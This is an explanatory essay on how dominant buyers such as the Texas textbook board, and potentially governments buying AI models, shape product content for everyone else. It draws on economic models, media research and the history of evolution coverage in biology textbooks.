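# How Dominant Buyers Shape the Values of a Product Everyone Else Receives

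## What does it mean for one buyer to shape a product for everyone?

In 1994, 22 American states approved textbooks centrally, and their schools bought mainly from the approved lists. That February, the Texas board ordered more than 300 changes to five high school health books. One book gave the success rate of condoms as 88 to 98 percent, and the board kept only the lower figure. Viadero reported in *Health Textbooks In Tex. Attacked From Both Sides* (1994) that publishers generally sold their Texas books nationwide, so a pupil in another state could receive a book that the Texas board had edited.

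A seller with one very large customer may have to choose between making a special version for that customer and changing the product for everyone. People have argued about the second possibility for decades with schoolbooks, and more recently with European regulation and the speech rules of online platforms. Governments now buy general AI models as well as regulate them, and some have views on how those models should treat contested subjects. If a developer gives way to one government, the model's answers may also change for everyone else.

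A dominant buyer is a customer, or a market under one authority, whose loss would cost the seller a large share of its revenue. The classic example is an adoption state, which approves a list of textbooks from which its districts mainly buy. Texas and California are the largest adoption states. Spillover is a change that the dominant buyer's demand causes in what other customers receive.

Spillover can be much smaller than the demand behind it. According to Viadero, before the vote the Texas board had sent the state's education officials a list of over 1,000 possible edits to the health books. The education commissioner reviewed between 500 and 600 of them, and the board eventually ordered about 300. Publishers may not have made all of those, and only the edits that reached classrooms outside Texas count as spillover.

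### Where a model's defaults come from

An AI model's default values are how it answers, refuses or takes sides when no user or customer has told it otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot whether minimum wages reduce employment, without saying what kind of answer they want, gets the default.

Developers build these defaults in stages. They first train the model to predict text in an enormous body of writing, and it absorbs many of the attitudes in that writing. Then, in post-training, they shape the model's behavior by rewarding some kinds of answers over others. Finally, the developer or a business building on the model can add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message.

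Some developers write down the behavior they are aiming for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models toward this text and evaluates them against it. The document contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which no user or business customer can switch off, and a larger set of overridable defaults, which OpenAI describes as a best guess for cases where nobody has stated a preference. One of the company's examples is a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and should not begin by asking the user to justify selling tobacco. Another developer could reasonably have settled that the other way, and so could OpenAI, if a large enough customer cared. (Hard rules count as default values too in the sense used above, since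 they also determine what a user gets without asking.)

Hints in the conversation can change the defaults for tone and length, but OpenAI wants truthfulness and objectivity to yield only to an explicit instruction. The company rewrote the Spec in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new text as organized around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority basically unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new text the model can take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

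So on political subjects, where a government is most likely to have demands, the developer's choice applies to every user who doesn't write an explicit instruction against it. Most people probably never write one. They may not know what the default is or that they could change it.

A change in the document is weak evidence of a change in the product, though. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and a system prompt can alter answers while the published text stays the same. Finding out what customers receive requires asking the model the same questions before and after.

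### Buyers and regulators

A buyer can refuse to pay for a product, while a regulator can close a market even to customers who would have paid. Texas acted as a buyer in 2002. *Texas Board Adopts Scores Of New Textbooks* (Manzo, 2002) reports that the state had earmarked nearly $250 million for history and social studies books, and its list determined which of them districts could buy with state money. Florida acted more like a regulator in January 2023, when its education department blocked a new course, Advanced Placement African American Studies, from the state's curriculum (Georgetown Free Speech Project, *College Board purges material from AP African American studies course*). The College Board, a nonprofit, designs such courses for high schools across the country.

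A seller deciding whether to edit a paragraph mostly needs to know how much money depends on it, so a regulator's threat and a buyer's threat look alike. Either way, the seller stands to lose the revenue from that market, and it will compare that loss with the cost of giving in. The threats differ in smaller ways. A regulator's rule usually binds competitors too, so complying doesn't put the seller at a disadvantage, whereas a seller who turns down a buyer may lose the contract to a rival. A regulator may also be able to impose fines, while a buyer can ordinarily do no more than refuse to buy.

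Sellers may change a product before a dominant buyer asks them to. During the 2002 Texas adoption, Manzo writes, publishers began changing their books without direction from the board, after critics objected. One publisher replaced "millions of years" with "over time" in a passage on glacier movement, to avoid contradicting the biblical time span for creation. Jay Diskey, who ran the schools division of the American publishers' trade association, explained the attitude to The EDU Ledger: "Why would we walk in with stuff that we know might be rejected?" Some of a dominant buyer's influence will therefore not appear in a record of its formal demands.

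### Four responses to a demand

William Talkington, president of the publisher Holt, Rinehart and Winston, listed his company's options after the 1994 vote. It could withdraw from Texas, produce a separate edition for Texas, or try to sell the Texas edition elsewhere. A seller can also leave the product unchanged and accept the lost sales.

The standard reason given for changing the product for everyone is the customization cost, meaning the fixed cost of making, testing and maintaining a separate version. In 2002, publishers generally told the House Research Organization, which prepares briefings for the Texas House of Representatives, that separate versions for Texas, California and Florida were uneconomical, so a version made for one of those states was usually the one they published nationally. Diskey said instead that substitutions were easy and that no publisher would risk putting one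 state's controversial material into a book for every market, but he was speaking for companies with an obvious interest in reassuring the other states. Still, the same article reports that Idaho, with 279,000 pupils, could sometimes get changes as easily as Texas, with 4.8 million. If that is right, even quite a small customer can get its own version, though size matters for changing the version everyone else receives.

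A seller can make a separate version for a dominant buyer. In 2004 Holt added a definition of marriage as a "lifelong union between a husband and a wife" to its middle school health books for Texas. A spokesman told The Washington Times (2004) that the company did not plan to add the definition to books for other states. Texas got the wording it wanted and, if Holt kept to that plan, the books for other states did not change.

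A publisher can leave the market, as Holt did with its health book in March 1994, a month after Talkington set out the options. Rhizome's *Holt, Rinehart and Winston Health Textbook*, an archive entry on the dispute, records that the revisions were economically unfeasible and that ethical issues were at stake. So at least one of the five books in the opening example probably never reached anyone with the Texas edits.

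**Refuse and bear the loss.** In 2014 Houghton Mifflin Harcourt declined to expand the coverage of Moses and other Judeo-Christian influences in a government textbook. It pulled the book from the state's approval process just before the final vote, explaining that it had designed the text for a national market, The Texas Tribune (2014) reported. This looks a lot like leaving, and the line between the two is blurry. But Texas had loosened its funding rules in 2011, and districts could now also buy unlisted books that fit the state's curriculum standards. Giving up the board's approval no longer meant giving up every possible sale. (The book did not meet all of those standards, which must have narrowed the opening.)

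Only the first of these responses produces spillover. A dominant buyer can get everything it demands without changing what other customers receive.

### What would prove spillover

Showing spillover requires evidence of a change that happened outside the market making the demand, came after the demand, and would not have happened without it. The last condition is the hardest to prove, as the dispute over the College Board's African American Studies course shows. Florida blocked the course on January 12, 2023. On February 1, the College Board published its official national framework, which left out some of the material Florida had opposed. The state's education department then wrote that the changes were "by no coincidence", but the College Board denied this the next day and credited feedback from educators and experts, according to K-12 Dive (2023).

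The College Board made two further arguments. It told NPR (2023) that the revisions were "substantially complete" weeks before Florida shared its objections, and it pointed out in its written reply to the state that nobody in the department had seen the official framework before it was final. The second argument doesn't help much, because an organization can react to an objection without showing the objector its draft. The first is a real defense, and dated drafts could test it, though even early drafts would not rule out that the writers had anticipated the objection. In December 2023 the College Board restored some topics that it had made optional (Najarro, *The Revised AP African American Studies*, 2023). It may have been undoing a concession, or just responding to more feedback. The change was national and came after Florida's letter, but its cause remains in dispute.

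A more systematic approach is to study many changes and include a comparison. Adukia and Harrison (2026), in *Separation of Church and State Curricula?*, looked for periods in which only one of Texas and California revised its curriculum standards. They listed the words that were new in the revised standards and counted them in both states' textbooks, before and after each state next adopted books. If the words also become more common in the books of the state that did not revise its standards, spillover is a likely explanation. As a check, they repeated the exercise with words drawn at random from the revising state's standards for other subjects, whose frequency should not rise in the same way. A national trend could still have changed both the standards in one state and the books in the other, and I think that problem is unavoidable with only two states.

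A spillover ratio can measure this effect by dividing the change outside the demanding market by the change inside it. Suppose a publisher's history book has 4 pages on railroads in every state. One large state demands more, and the next edition has 14 pages there and 6 elsewhere. The coverage grew by 10 pages in the large state and 2 elsewhere, so the ratio is 0.2. But if a rival that sells nothing in the large state went from 4 pages to 5 over the same years, one page of the growth would probably have happened without the demand. The demand then accounts for 9 pages in the large state and 1 elsewhere, and the ratio drops to about 0.11.

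A ratio of 0 means that other customers' product did not change, and 1 means that it changed as much as the dominant buyer's did. If the seller refuses the change or leaves the market, the ratio is undefined because there is no changed product in the market to divide by.

Without the rival's book, a researcher might use the publisher's own edition for the other states as the baseline, and would then credit the demand with 8 extra pages (10 minus 2) when the true figure is 9. *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States* (2025) describes the same problem in studies of gun laws. If one state's law also affects the states used for comparison, those states are no longer true controls, and the estimate shrinks toward zero. If the spillover between the publisher's two editions were complete, both would have 14 pages, and the comparison would show no effect.

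Ratios from different products are only roughly comparable. One study may count words per thousand in a textbook, while another counts the share of questions that a chatbot refuses, and these measures can't be converted into each other. "Outside" may mean one other state or the rest of the world. It is reasonable to draw conclusions from a difference between 0.1 and 0.8, but not from one between 0.2 and 0.3. The ratio also doesn't measure how much a change matters. If a publisher replaced "millions of years" with "over time" in a passage about glaciers, and did so in every copy it printed, it would score a full 1 for changing three words.

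## When does it pay a seller to give every customer what the largest one wants?

The publisher probably lost hardly any sales outside Texas by replacing "millions of years" with "over time", while a separate printing for Texas would have been expensive. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how a seller might weigh such losses.

Suppose a seller has yearly revenue R, and one large buyer supplies a share s of it. That buyer will leave unless the product reflects its values. If the other customers had to take those values too, they would withdraw a fraction k of their spending. A separate version for the large buyer would cost F a year.

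Changing the product for everyone then costs the seller (1 − s)kR, the money the other customers withdraw. Making a separate version costs F, and refusing costs sR, the large buyer's entire business. A seller that cares only about money will choose the option that costs least, so it changes everyone's product only when (1 − s)kR is smaller than both F and sR.

Let R be $100 million and s be 10 percent, so the large buyer spends $10 million and everyone else together spends $90 million.

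| k | F | Loss from changing it for everyone | Loss from a separate version | Loss from refusing | What the seller does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $5 million | $4.5 million | $5 million | $10 million | Gives everyone the large buyer's values |
| 20% | $5 million | $18 million | $5 million | $10 million | Makes a separate version |
| 20% | $30 million | $18 million | $30 million | $10 million | Refuses |

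The large buyer is the same size in every row, but only the top row produces spillover. (For a product that is expensive to supply, the seller should count the profit on each sale instead of the revenue.)

If F is $5 million, the seller changes everyone's product when k is below 5.6 percent and makes a separate version when k is higher. If a separate version were impossible, the seller would change everyone's product up to a k of 11.1 percent. Above that, the other customers would withdraw more than a ninth of their spending, and losing the large buyer, who provides a tenth of the revenue, would cost the seller less. For a buyer with 30 percent of the revenue, this limit would be 43 percent.

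The seller's size matters too, because F is a fixed cost. If this company grew to $1 billion in revenue and a separate version still cost $5 million, it would make one once k passed 0.6 percent. Spillover should become rarer as a company grows, unless versions also become more expensive to make. Similarly, the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies follow European rules worldwide only if splitting the product between markets is impractical or too costly.

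Spillover is likeliest, then, on matters that other customers do not notice or do not mind. The glacier wording fits this description. Holt's definition of marriage was a far more visible change, and the company planned to keep it in the Texas books. (It may also matter whether the buyer requires a topic or bans one, since readers can more easily notice an unwanted chapter than a missing one.)

A dominant buyer that makes many demands may have less influence over other customers than one that makes only a few. Suppose that applying each demand to everyone would lose the seller 1 percent of its other customers' spending. Five demands would cost $4.5 million, less than the $5 million price of a separate version, so the seller would put them into everyone's product. Ten would cost $9 million, so the seller would build the separate version and have no reason to put any of the ten into the common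 one.

### Customers who mind but stay

The fraction k measures how much money other customers withdraw, which can be very different from how much they dislike the change. Spence, an economist, analyzed this gap in 1975 for a monopolist that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. Such a seller responds to its marginal customers, who are close to not buying. Others would keep buying even if the product became much worse for them, and the price they pay isn't a measure of how much they care about its quality.

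Suppose a magazine has 1,000 subscribers and charges them all the same price. Half of them value a subscription at $150 and half at $100. The publisher charges $100 and takes in $100,000, because charging $150 would bring in only $75,000. A new editorial line then makes the magazine worth $30 less to the keener half and $5 more to the others. The publisher can now raise the price to $105 without losing anyone and earn an extra $5,000. The keener readers still subscribe, but they are worse off by $35 each, or $17,500 in total. In this case k is zero.

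The same reasoning applies to products that connect groups of users, such as payment cards. In *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, Weyl showed that a profit-maximizing platform considers only the benefits that marginal users get from other users' presence.

A dominant buyer that is ready to walk away is a marginal customer with a very large budget. A small school district that needs a biology textbook by August and has few to choose from is not marginal, because it will probably buy one even if it dislikes the content. Spillover is therefore likely when other customers don't notice or mind a change, and also when they mind a great deal but have nowhere else to go, so stable sales after a change are poor evidence that customers accepted it.

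A seller can avoid some of this by offering several versions. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a company that knows the range of its customers' tastes but can't tell one customer from another before the sale or stop resale afterwards. It has to design its product line so that each kind of customer picks the version intended for them. A government that negotiates a contract has already identified itself, so most of this difficulty disappears and the seller mainly faces the cost of making the government's version.

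### Large groups and what the media offer them

A large group can also affect what others receive even if it demands nothing. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) uses the term for the effect consumers have on each other when their numbers determine which products are worth offering. Someone who wants Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, will find it only if enough other people there want it too.

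One of Waldfogel's examples shows how such an effect can do harm. A fruit seller needs ten customers to survive, and a town has five people who eat only apples and five who prefer bananas but will settle for apples. An apple seller can serve all ten. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, so the apple seller is left with five and closes. The apple eaters lose their fruit, although nobody asked for its removal. If a seller needed only one customer to survive, both fruits would remain on sale, so the harm depends on fixed costs, as spillover does in the model above.

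Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets in 1997. A format counted as Black-targeted if more than half of its listeners nationally were Black. These formats drew 61 percent of Black listeners and only about 3 percent of white ones, so tastes differed sharply. Across markets, an additional million white residents was associated with an estimated 4.6 more white-targeted stations and 0.6 fewer Black-targeted ones. An additional million Black residents was associated with an estimated 6.9 more Black-targeted stations and 12.8 fewer white-targeted ones.

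The last number looks implausible because it is for a million people, far more than the usual difference between these markets. The 100 markets with separate data on Black listeners had 190,000 Black residents on average, and for that many people the estimates imply about 1.3 more Black-targeted stations and 2.4 fewer white-targeted ones. The effects across groups are also less certain than the effects within them. The published version, *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 2003), covers 247 markets and describes the effects across groups as much smaller.

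Listening habits help explain why a minority could have such a large effect on the majority's stations. Where no station targeted Black listeners, they listened to white-targeted stations, because there was nothing else. In markets with one Black-targeted station, about two thirds still did, and in markets with four or more, only a third. Yet the share of Black residents listening to the radio at any given time hardly differed, at 17.3 percent in the markets with no Black-targeted station and 18.3 percent in those with four or more. A station manager in a city without alternatives could easily have concluded that these listeners were satisfied. (The comparison is between different cities, so other differences between them may play a part.)

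Newspapers are a closer parallel to a product with one set of values for everyone. *Preference Externalities in Media Markets*, a survey of this research, reports that a daily newspaper market tends to support a single product, while a radio market often supports several. In *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, George and Waldfogel (2003) found that Black and white residents were each more likely to buy a daily paper where their own group was larger. The same was true of Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents, but not of groups that differed in education or income. So a group's size seems to matter mainly when its tastes are distinctive.

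Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated the resulting bias in radio. They found that the actual mix of stations would be the best possible one only for a planner who gave white listeners' satisfaction two to three times as much weight as Black listeners'.

These results make it very plausible that revenue determines whose tastes a common product serves. But the radio studies are mostly about which stations exist, and listeners are not a single customer with a list of demands. The studies provide no direct evidence of how an existing seller responds when one buyer threatens to leave.

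### What does it cost to displease the other customers?

The best available estimate of something like k comes from newspapers. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the political slant of 429 American dailies by comparing their news coverage with speeches in Congress. They looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers that used more of the Republican phrases in their news stories scored as further to the right.

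Gentzkow and Shapiro then used circulation by zip code for 290 of the papers. Within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes where a larger share of political donors gave to Republicans. From this pattern they estimated how much readers value a paper that agrees with them, and calculated each paper's most profitable slant. The average paper was close to it, about a third of a standard deviation away. Moving one standard deviation from the most profitable slant would cost the average paper about 18 percent of its variable profit (its revenue minus the costs that depend on how many copies it sells).

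If k is 18 percent, the seller in the worked example would lose $16.2 million by changing its product for everyone and $10 million by refusing, so refusing would be better even if a separate version were impossible. The large buyer would have to account for just over 15 percent of revenue before giving in became cheaper. But the estimate of 18 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true loss could be close to nothing or more than a third of variable profit.

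A small shift in slant would cost much less than a proportional share of the 18 percent, because losses near the most profitable point grow roughly with the square of the distance from it. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would cost about one sixteenth as much, or 1.1 percent. The seller in the example would then lose only $1 million by changing everyone's product, well below the cost of a separate version. A dominant buyer could therefore obtain a slight change in everyone's product much more easily than a large one. Slight changes are also the hardest to measure, which makes spillover difficult to detect.

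Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that a market that voted 10 percentage points more Republican had a newspaper about 0.4 standard deviations further to the right. Differences between readers explained roughly 20 percent of the variation in measured slant, but an estimated 63 percent of that variation is measurement error, so readers may explain about half of the real differences.

A newspaper's slant and its readers' politics could be related because the newspaper persuades its readers. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted how people in each market vote from church attendance there between 1972 and 1998, since a local paper is unlikely to affect whether people go to church. The relationship between slant and politics was about as strong as before.

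The link between a paper's slant and its local readers also held among papers with the same owner, so a company with papers in several cities tended to give each city the slant that suited it. This is evidence for separate versions more than for spillover. Each paper already had its own reporters and editors, so adapting the coverage to local readers probably cost the owner little, and F was close to zero.

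### Can a buyer be too important to threaten to leave?

In the worked example, a larger share s always helps the buyer, because it raises the seller's cost of refusing and reduces the revenue that other customers can withdraw. But the example assumes the buyer would leave if refused, and a very large buyer may have trouble making that threat believable.

*Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Position* (Raskovich, 2003) studies buyers whose purchases determine whether the supplier produces at all. If the other customers' payments don't cover the supplier's costs, the pivotal buyer has to make up the difference or go without the product. An earlier version, *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Power* (Raskovich, 2000), concluded that merging to become pivotal always tends to weaken the buyers' position. This contradicts the usual view that a supplier must give in to a customer it can't survive without.

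Suppose that a textbook costs 50 to produce and a large state values it at 60. If the other states' payments already cover the cost, the large state and the publisher bargain over the 60, and with an even split the state pays 30. If the other states pay only 30, the large state must first cover the missing 20. It then splits the remaining 40 of its value evenly with the publisher, so it pays 20 plus 20, or 40. It pays more because the publisher knows there will be no book if the state doesn't buy it.

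Adilov and Alexander (2002), in *Asymmetric Bargaining Power and Pivotal Buyers*, showed that the result can reverse if buyers' bargaining power grows with their size. They suggest that a larger buyer may know more about prices and contract terms, employ better negotiators, and be more patient or more willing to take risks. In their numerical example, a supplier has costs of 50, and three buyers value its product at 80, 56 and 40. The buyer at 80 is the strongest negotiator and pays only 16, while the buyer at 40 pays 28. Together they pay 44, which is 6 less than the supplier's costs, so the buyer at 56 is pivotal and pays 36. The strongest negotiator pays the least partly because another buyer has to cover the shortfall.

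Inderst and Montez (2019), in *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*, found that in a model with several buyers and several sellers, a larger buyer pays more per unit when buyers have little bargaining power and less per unit when they have more.

All of these models concern prices, but a seller can also make concessions on values when it bargains. The pivotal buyer's weakness should carry over to that bargaining when the buyer needs this particular product and nobody else makes a good substitute, but it matters less when substitutes exist. When Holt withdrew its health book from Texas in 1994, the state still had books from other publishers, so it didn't have to give way. A buyer that provides 10 percent of a profitable company's revenue isn't pivotal in Raskovich's sense anyway, because the company would survive without it.

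### Competition, backlash, reputation and conviction

Competition changes several of the numbers. If a rival keeps its product as it was, dissatisfied customers can switch to it. Suppose k rises from 5 to 15 percent as a result. Changing the product for everyone would then lose $13.5 million, so the seller would choose the $5 million separate version. *The New York Times and the Market for Local News* (George and Waldfogel, 2006) describes this kind of switching among newspaper readers. A reader in Fargo who wants high-quality national news can drop the local paper for a national one.

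But a rival also makes it easier for the large buyer to leave, which makes its threat more believable. And if every seller gives in, the other customers again have no alternative, and k falls. A regulator whose rule binds the whole industry could get every seller to give in more easily than a buyer negotiating with one company could. A seller could still profit by staying out of the demanding market and serving the customers who disliked the change, if there were enough of them to cover its fixed costs.

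Competition doesn't guarantee that sellers will pay attention to what customers value, either. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) extends Spence's analysis to markets with several sellers, where a marginal customer may be choosing between two companies as well as deciding whether to buy at all. If everyone values an improvement equally, a monopolist would provide the right amount of quality, but competing sellers can provide too little. This happens when customers won by a price cut are more likely to come from rivals than customers won by an improvement in quality.

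**Backlash.** Some customers may object to the seller giving in, even if their own product stays the same. In the table's middle row, the seller makes a separate version for $5 million. If 6 percent of the other customers' spending disappeared in protest, the total loss would be $10.4 million, and refusing would cost slightly less. The newspaper estimate doesn't apply here because it measures how readers respond to content, not to a company giving in.

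The large buyer may also be able to punish a refusal. In the table's last row, refusing costs the seller $10 million and changing the product for everyone costs $18 million, so the seller refuses. If the buyer could destroy another $10 million of the seller's business, for example by pressing other customers to leave, refusing would cost $20 million and everyone would get the buyer's values. Governments are more likely than private customers to have this power.

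Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that American politicians used such power successfully on local newspapers in 2005. Once they accounted for readers' politics, papers in states with Republican governors were, if anything, slightly further left, and the data rule out a rightward shift of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation. It is doubtful that this finding carries over to companies that depend on government contracts or permits.

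The example also covers only one year and one demand, but a seller's reputation lasts longer. Giving in to one buyer may encourage others to make demands, some in the opposite direction. Suppose a second buyer, also with 10 percent of the revenue, would leave if it received the first buyer's values, while the remaining customers would withdraw 5 percent as before. Changing the product for everyone would then lose the seller $14 million, $10 million from the second buyer and $4 million from the remaining customers, and a separate version would be much cheaper. If the seller can afford the extra versions, two large buyers with opposite views may protect the other customers from having either buyer's values imposed on them.

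Finally, the people who run or staff a company may give up money for their convictions. Holt mentioned ethical issues as well as costs when it left Texas. Among newspapers, however, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that ownership explained only about 4 percent of the variation in slant, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also roughly calculated whether a newspaper would profit from following its reporters' views instead of its readers'. If the two differed by a standard deviation, pleasing readers would raise variable profit by 18 percent. Salaries for reporters and editors came to about 10 percent of variable profit, so following the reporters would be more profitable only if reporters willing to write what readers wanted cost 180 percent more than local ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro considered this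 unlikely because newspapers hire from a national pool. An AI developer that depends on a few scarce researchers might have to take its staff's objections more seriously.

Another reason not to apply the finding about owners directly to AI is that Gentzkow and Shapiro left out The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, USA Today and The Christian Science Monitor because these papers had no well-defined local market. A widely used AI model is more like those four papers than like a city daily. Its developer sells to people across the political spectrum, so no single local audience determines the most profitable answer, and the owners may have more room to follow their own views.

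## Did Texas decide what schoolbooks said in other states?

Schoolbook publishers, like the national newspapers, sold one product to readers who disagreed about what it should contain. Texas was their second largest customer after California, and many people in the trade believed its preferences shaped the books everyone else bought. The best documented case is evolution in high school biology, because researchers have counted the pages and words on the subject in editions as far back as 1900.

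### How Texas chose its books

Heard (1982), in *Texas Board May Hear Dissent In Textbook-Selection Process*, described the procedure as it stood that year. Each winter the state board of education named the subjects and grades for which it would choose books and issued a "proclamation" listing the content it required. Publishers then placed copies in 20 centers around the state, where anyone could read them and file complaints. In August, critics presented their objections in person to a committee of 15 teachers. Citizens could criticize a book at these hearings but not defend it, and the publisher could reply only in writing. The committee then chose at most five books per subject, and the board made the final decision in November. Districts picked from the board's list and used the books for six to eight years.

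The board could also send books back for revision. In November 1982 it decided that the health books contained too little about the harm drugs do, and gave the publishers until December 1 to rewrite the chapters.

A publisher whose book missed the list therefore lost most of its Texas sales for years. Christianity Today's *Change Agents* reports that most sales representatives agreed a book that failed in Texas was much harder to sell anywhere else. The Texas Observer (1982) noted that the committee kept its reasons to itself, so the publisher might never learn why its book had missed the list.

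That September, for example, the committee rejected Scott, Foresman's *Land and People*, one of seven world geography books. The book contained a sentence about humans adapting biologically "as members of the animal kingdom", along with passages on the age of the earth. One committee member warned that listing it would bring trouble "all around Texas". This account comes from *Censorship of Evolution in Texas* by Schafersman (1982), who was campaigning against the state's rules on evolution. A publisher that heard about the case would probably have checked its own books for similar sentences.

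Even with only 8 percent of the national schoolbook market, by Schafersman's figure, Texas could influence books sold in other states because a separate Texas edition was expensive compared with what one book could earn there. Christianity Today reported an estimate that the state's biology adoption was worth about $2.5 million, or an average of half a million dollars for each of the five approved books. In 1985 a publisher said that producing two versions of a science textbook would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". These figures are for different states and different books, so the comparison is rough. Still, a separate edition could easily have used up most of a book's Texas revenue, which left the publisher to choose between pleasing Texas in every copy and giving up the state. Longreads' *The Couple Who Started the Textbook Wars* (2013) claims that sales in Texas alone could cover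 a book's production costs, making all other sales profit. For an average biology book, this would be true only if it cost no more than half a million dollars to produce.

The Texas legislature weakened the board in 1995. After that, the House Research Organization explained in 2002, the board could judge books only on factual accuracy, physical quality and coverage of the state curriculum. Books that covered the whole curriculum went on a "conforming" list, and those that covered at least half went on a "nonconforming" list. The state paid the full price of books on either list and up to 70 percent of the price of any other book.

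But the board also wrote the curriculum, and it could decide what the curriculum meant. In 2000 publishers asked state officials how to read a requirement that "most" of the words in first-grade reading passages be ones that pupils could sound out. The officials told them 51 percent. When the books came in, the board held out for 80 percent, and the publishers supplied additional passages at no extra cost to the state. (Additional passages are easy to leave out of other states' books, so this demand may have produced no spillover at all.)

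### Evolution after the Scopes trial

In July 1925 a Tennessee court tried John Scopes, a science teacher, for breaking the state's law against teaching evolution. Grabiner and Miller (1974), in *Effects of the Scopes Trial*, argued that high school textbooks played down evolution in the years that followed. They blamed scientists most, for neglecting what high schools taught, but accepted that other readers might blame publishers "for pursuing sales rather than quality". They found it most tragic that the books could change "with almost nobody noticing". If so few people noticed, changes made to satisfy one state could easily have reached schools in others.

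In October 1925, the Texas textbook commission ordered publishers to revise or remove "all objectionable features" in science books, according to Wilson's *Morons, Monkeys and Morality* (1974). The commission adopted Truman Moon's *Biology for Beginners* but required the deletion of three chapters on evolution. In other books, it replaced the word "evolution" with "development".

According to Wilson, publishers responded by printing one edition for Texas and other Southern states and another for the rest of the country. Wilson's main source for this is *The War on Modern Science*, a 1927 book whose author had clearly taken a side. Southern authors had already published their own history textbooks after the Civil War to compete with Northern ones, and by the 1960s people were calling the all-white editions sold in the South "mint julep" textbooks. So publishers were making separate versions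 long before modern printing made them cheap, at least when a whole region wanted the same thing.

Moon's book later became the standard example of a publisher giving in to religious pressure. In 1921 a portrait of Darwin faced the title page. In 1926 a cartoon of the human digestive tract replaced it, and by 1933 the word "evolution" was gone from the text.

Ronald Ladouceur, who compared the editions for the website Textbook History, found that this story leaves out a good deal. Moon had already exchanged Darwin for Louis Pasteur in 1924, the year before the trial, and his text changed little until the early 1930s. The word did disappear, but the subject took up 17 pages in 1921 and 68 pages in 1933, under the name "racial development". (Some of the growth may reflect a longer book, but hardly a fourfold increase.)

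Combined with Wilson's account, this suggests a spillover ratio near zero for the three chapters. Texas ordered them removed in 1925, but the editions that Ladouceur compared stayed much the same for years afterwards, so the publisher probably confined the cut to its Southern edition. The word "evolution", however, disappeared from the national book within eight years. A researcher who searched only for that word would therefore conclude that Texas had changed the book nationwide, even though a page count would suggest the opposite.

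Another book shows how small a concession could be. Arthur Clement's *Living Things* came out in 1924, and its publisher, unusually, issued a new edition a year later. Ladouceur compared the two for Textbook History and found only two changes besides the color of the cover. The index no longer listed "evolution," and Clement had rewritten 14 lines of a short biography of Darwin to avoid mentioning *On the Origin of Species*. The new edition still included natural selection. Texas bought the book, as a state property stamp in a 1932 reprint confirms. If the new edition replaced the old one everywhere, the spillover ratio for these changes was 1.

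Ladouceur also ranked 80 biology textbooks published between 1907 and 1969 by the priority they gave to evolution, again for *Textbook History*. That priority fell sharply in the decade before the Scopes trial, recovered by 1935, and dipped again between about 1945 and 1955. The trial therefore can't have caused the first decline, although the movement that led to it may have. Shapiro argues in *Trying Biology* that religious objections to evolution were already a major concern for the textbook industry before Scopes. Ladouceur's ranking depends on his judgment. For instance, he did not mark a book down for avoiding the word "evolution", and he did not always mark it down for leaving the subject to the end.

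He attributes the 1950s dip almost entirely to one book, *Modern Biology*, the successor to Moon's. But according to several sources, *Modern Biology* had half of the market from the late 1950s, so a change in it could have reached about half of the country's biology pupils.

Gerald Skoog, an education professor at Texas Tech University, examined 102 high school biology books published between 1900 and 1982 and counted the words they gave to 44 topics related to evolution. *Attention to Evolution in Textbooks Decreasing, Study Says* (Heard, 1982) reported that eight of the 14 books from the 1950s did not contain the word "evolution". The language of some books had also become milder. One 1938 textbook said that nobody who knew the facts doubted evolution and that the evidence for it was abundant. The 1954 edition said only that biologists agreed plants and animals had changed and were still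 changing.

Yet Skoog also found that the emphasis on evolution grew between 1900 and 1950, which fits Ladouceur's account much better than Grabiner and Miller's. Publishers in those decades seem to have been more willing to drop the word "evolution" than to stop covering the subject.

### The Gablers and the rule of 1974

The decline in coverage of evolution after the 1960s is better evidence of Texan influence. Coverage had grown sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, when the federal government paid the Biological Sciences Curriculum Study (BSCS) to write modern biology courses, all of which covered evolution throughout. The 16 BSCS books in Skoog's sample contained 39 percent of its roughly one million words on evolution, or about 24,000 words per book, compared with 7,000 in the others. Texas accepted the BSCS books at first. According to Christianity Today, the state adopted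 all three of the original textbooks in 1964, despite protests from fundamentalists.

Mel and Norma Gabler, a married couple from Longview, changed the state's position. They began checking schoolbooks in 1961, after their son found two versions of the Gettysburg Address in an encyclopedia, one without the words "under God". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Norma Gabler, 84; influenced school textbooks across the nation*, they wanted history books to call the American action in Grenada a "rescue" and not an "invasion". They also found hundreds of factual errors in ten history books, including a claim that President Truman dropped an atomic bomb to end the Korean War, and Texas fined the publishers almost $1 million for these errors in 1992.

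In August 1973 the Gablers wrote to the state's education commissioner to complain that biology books taught evolution as a fact and left out creation. The following May the board adopted a rule, which Schafersman quotes, requiring books that dealt with evolution to identify it as "only one of several explanations" of human origins. Books that covered evolution in any depth also had to carry a statement near the front that the material was theory, not fact. According to the board's minutes, the Gablers were satisfied.

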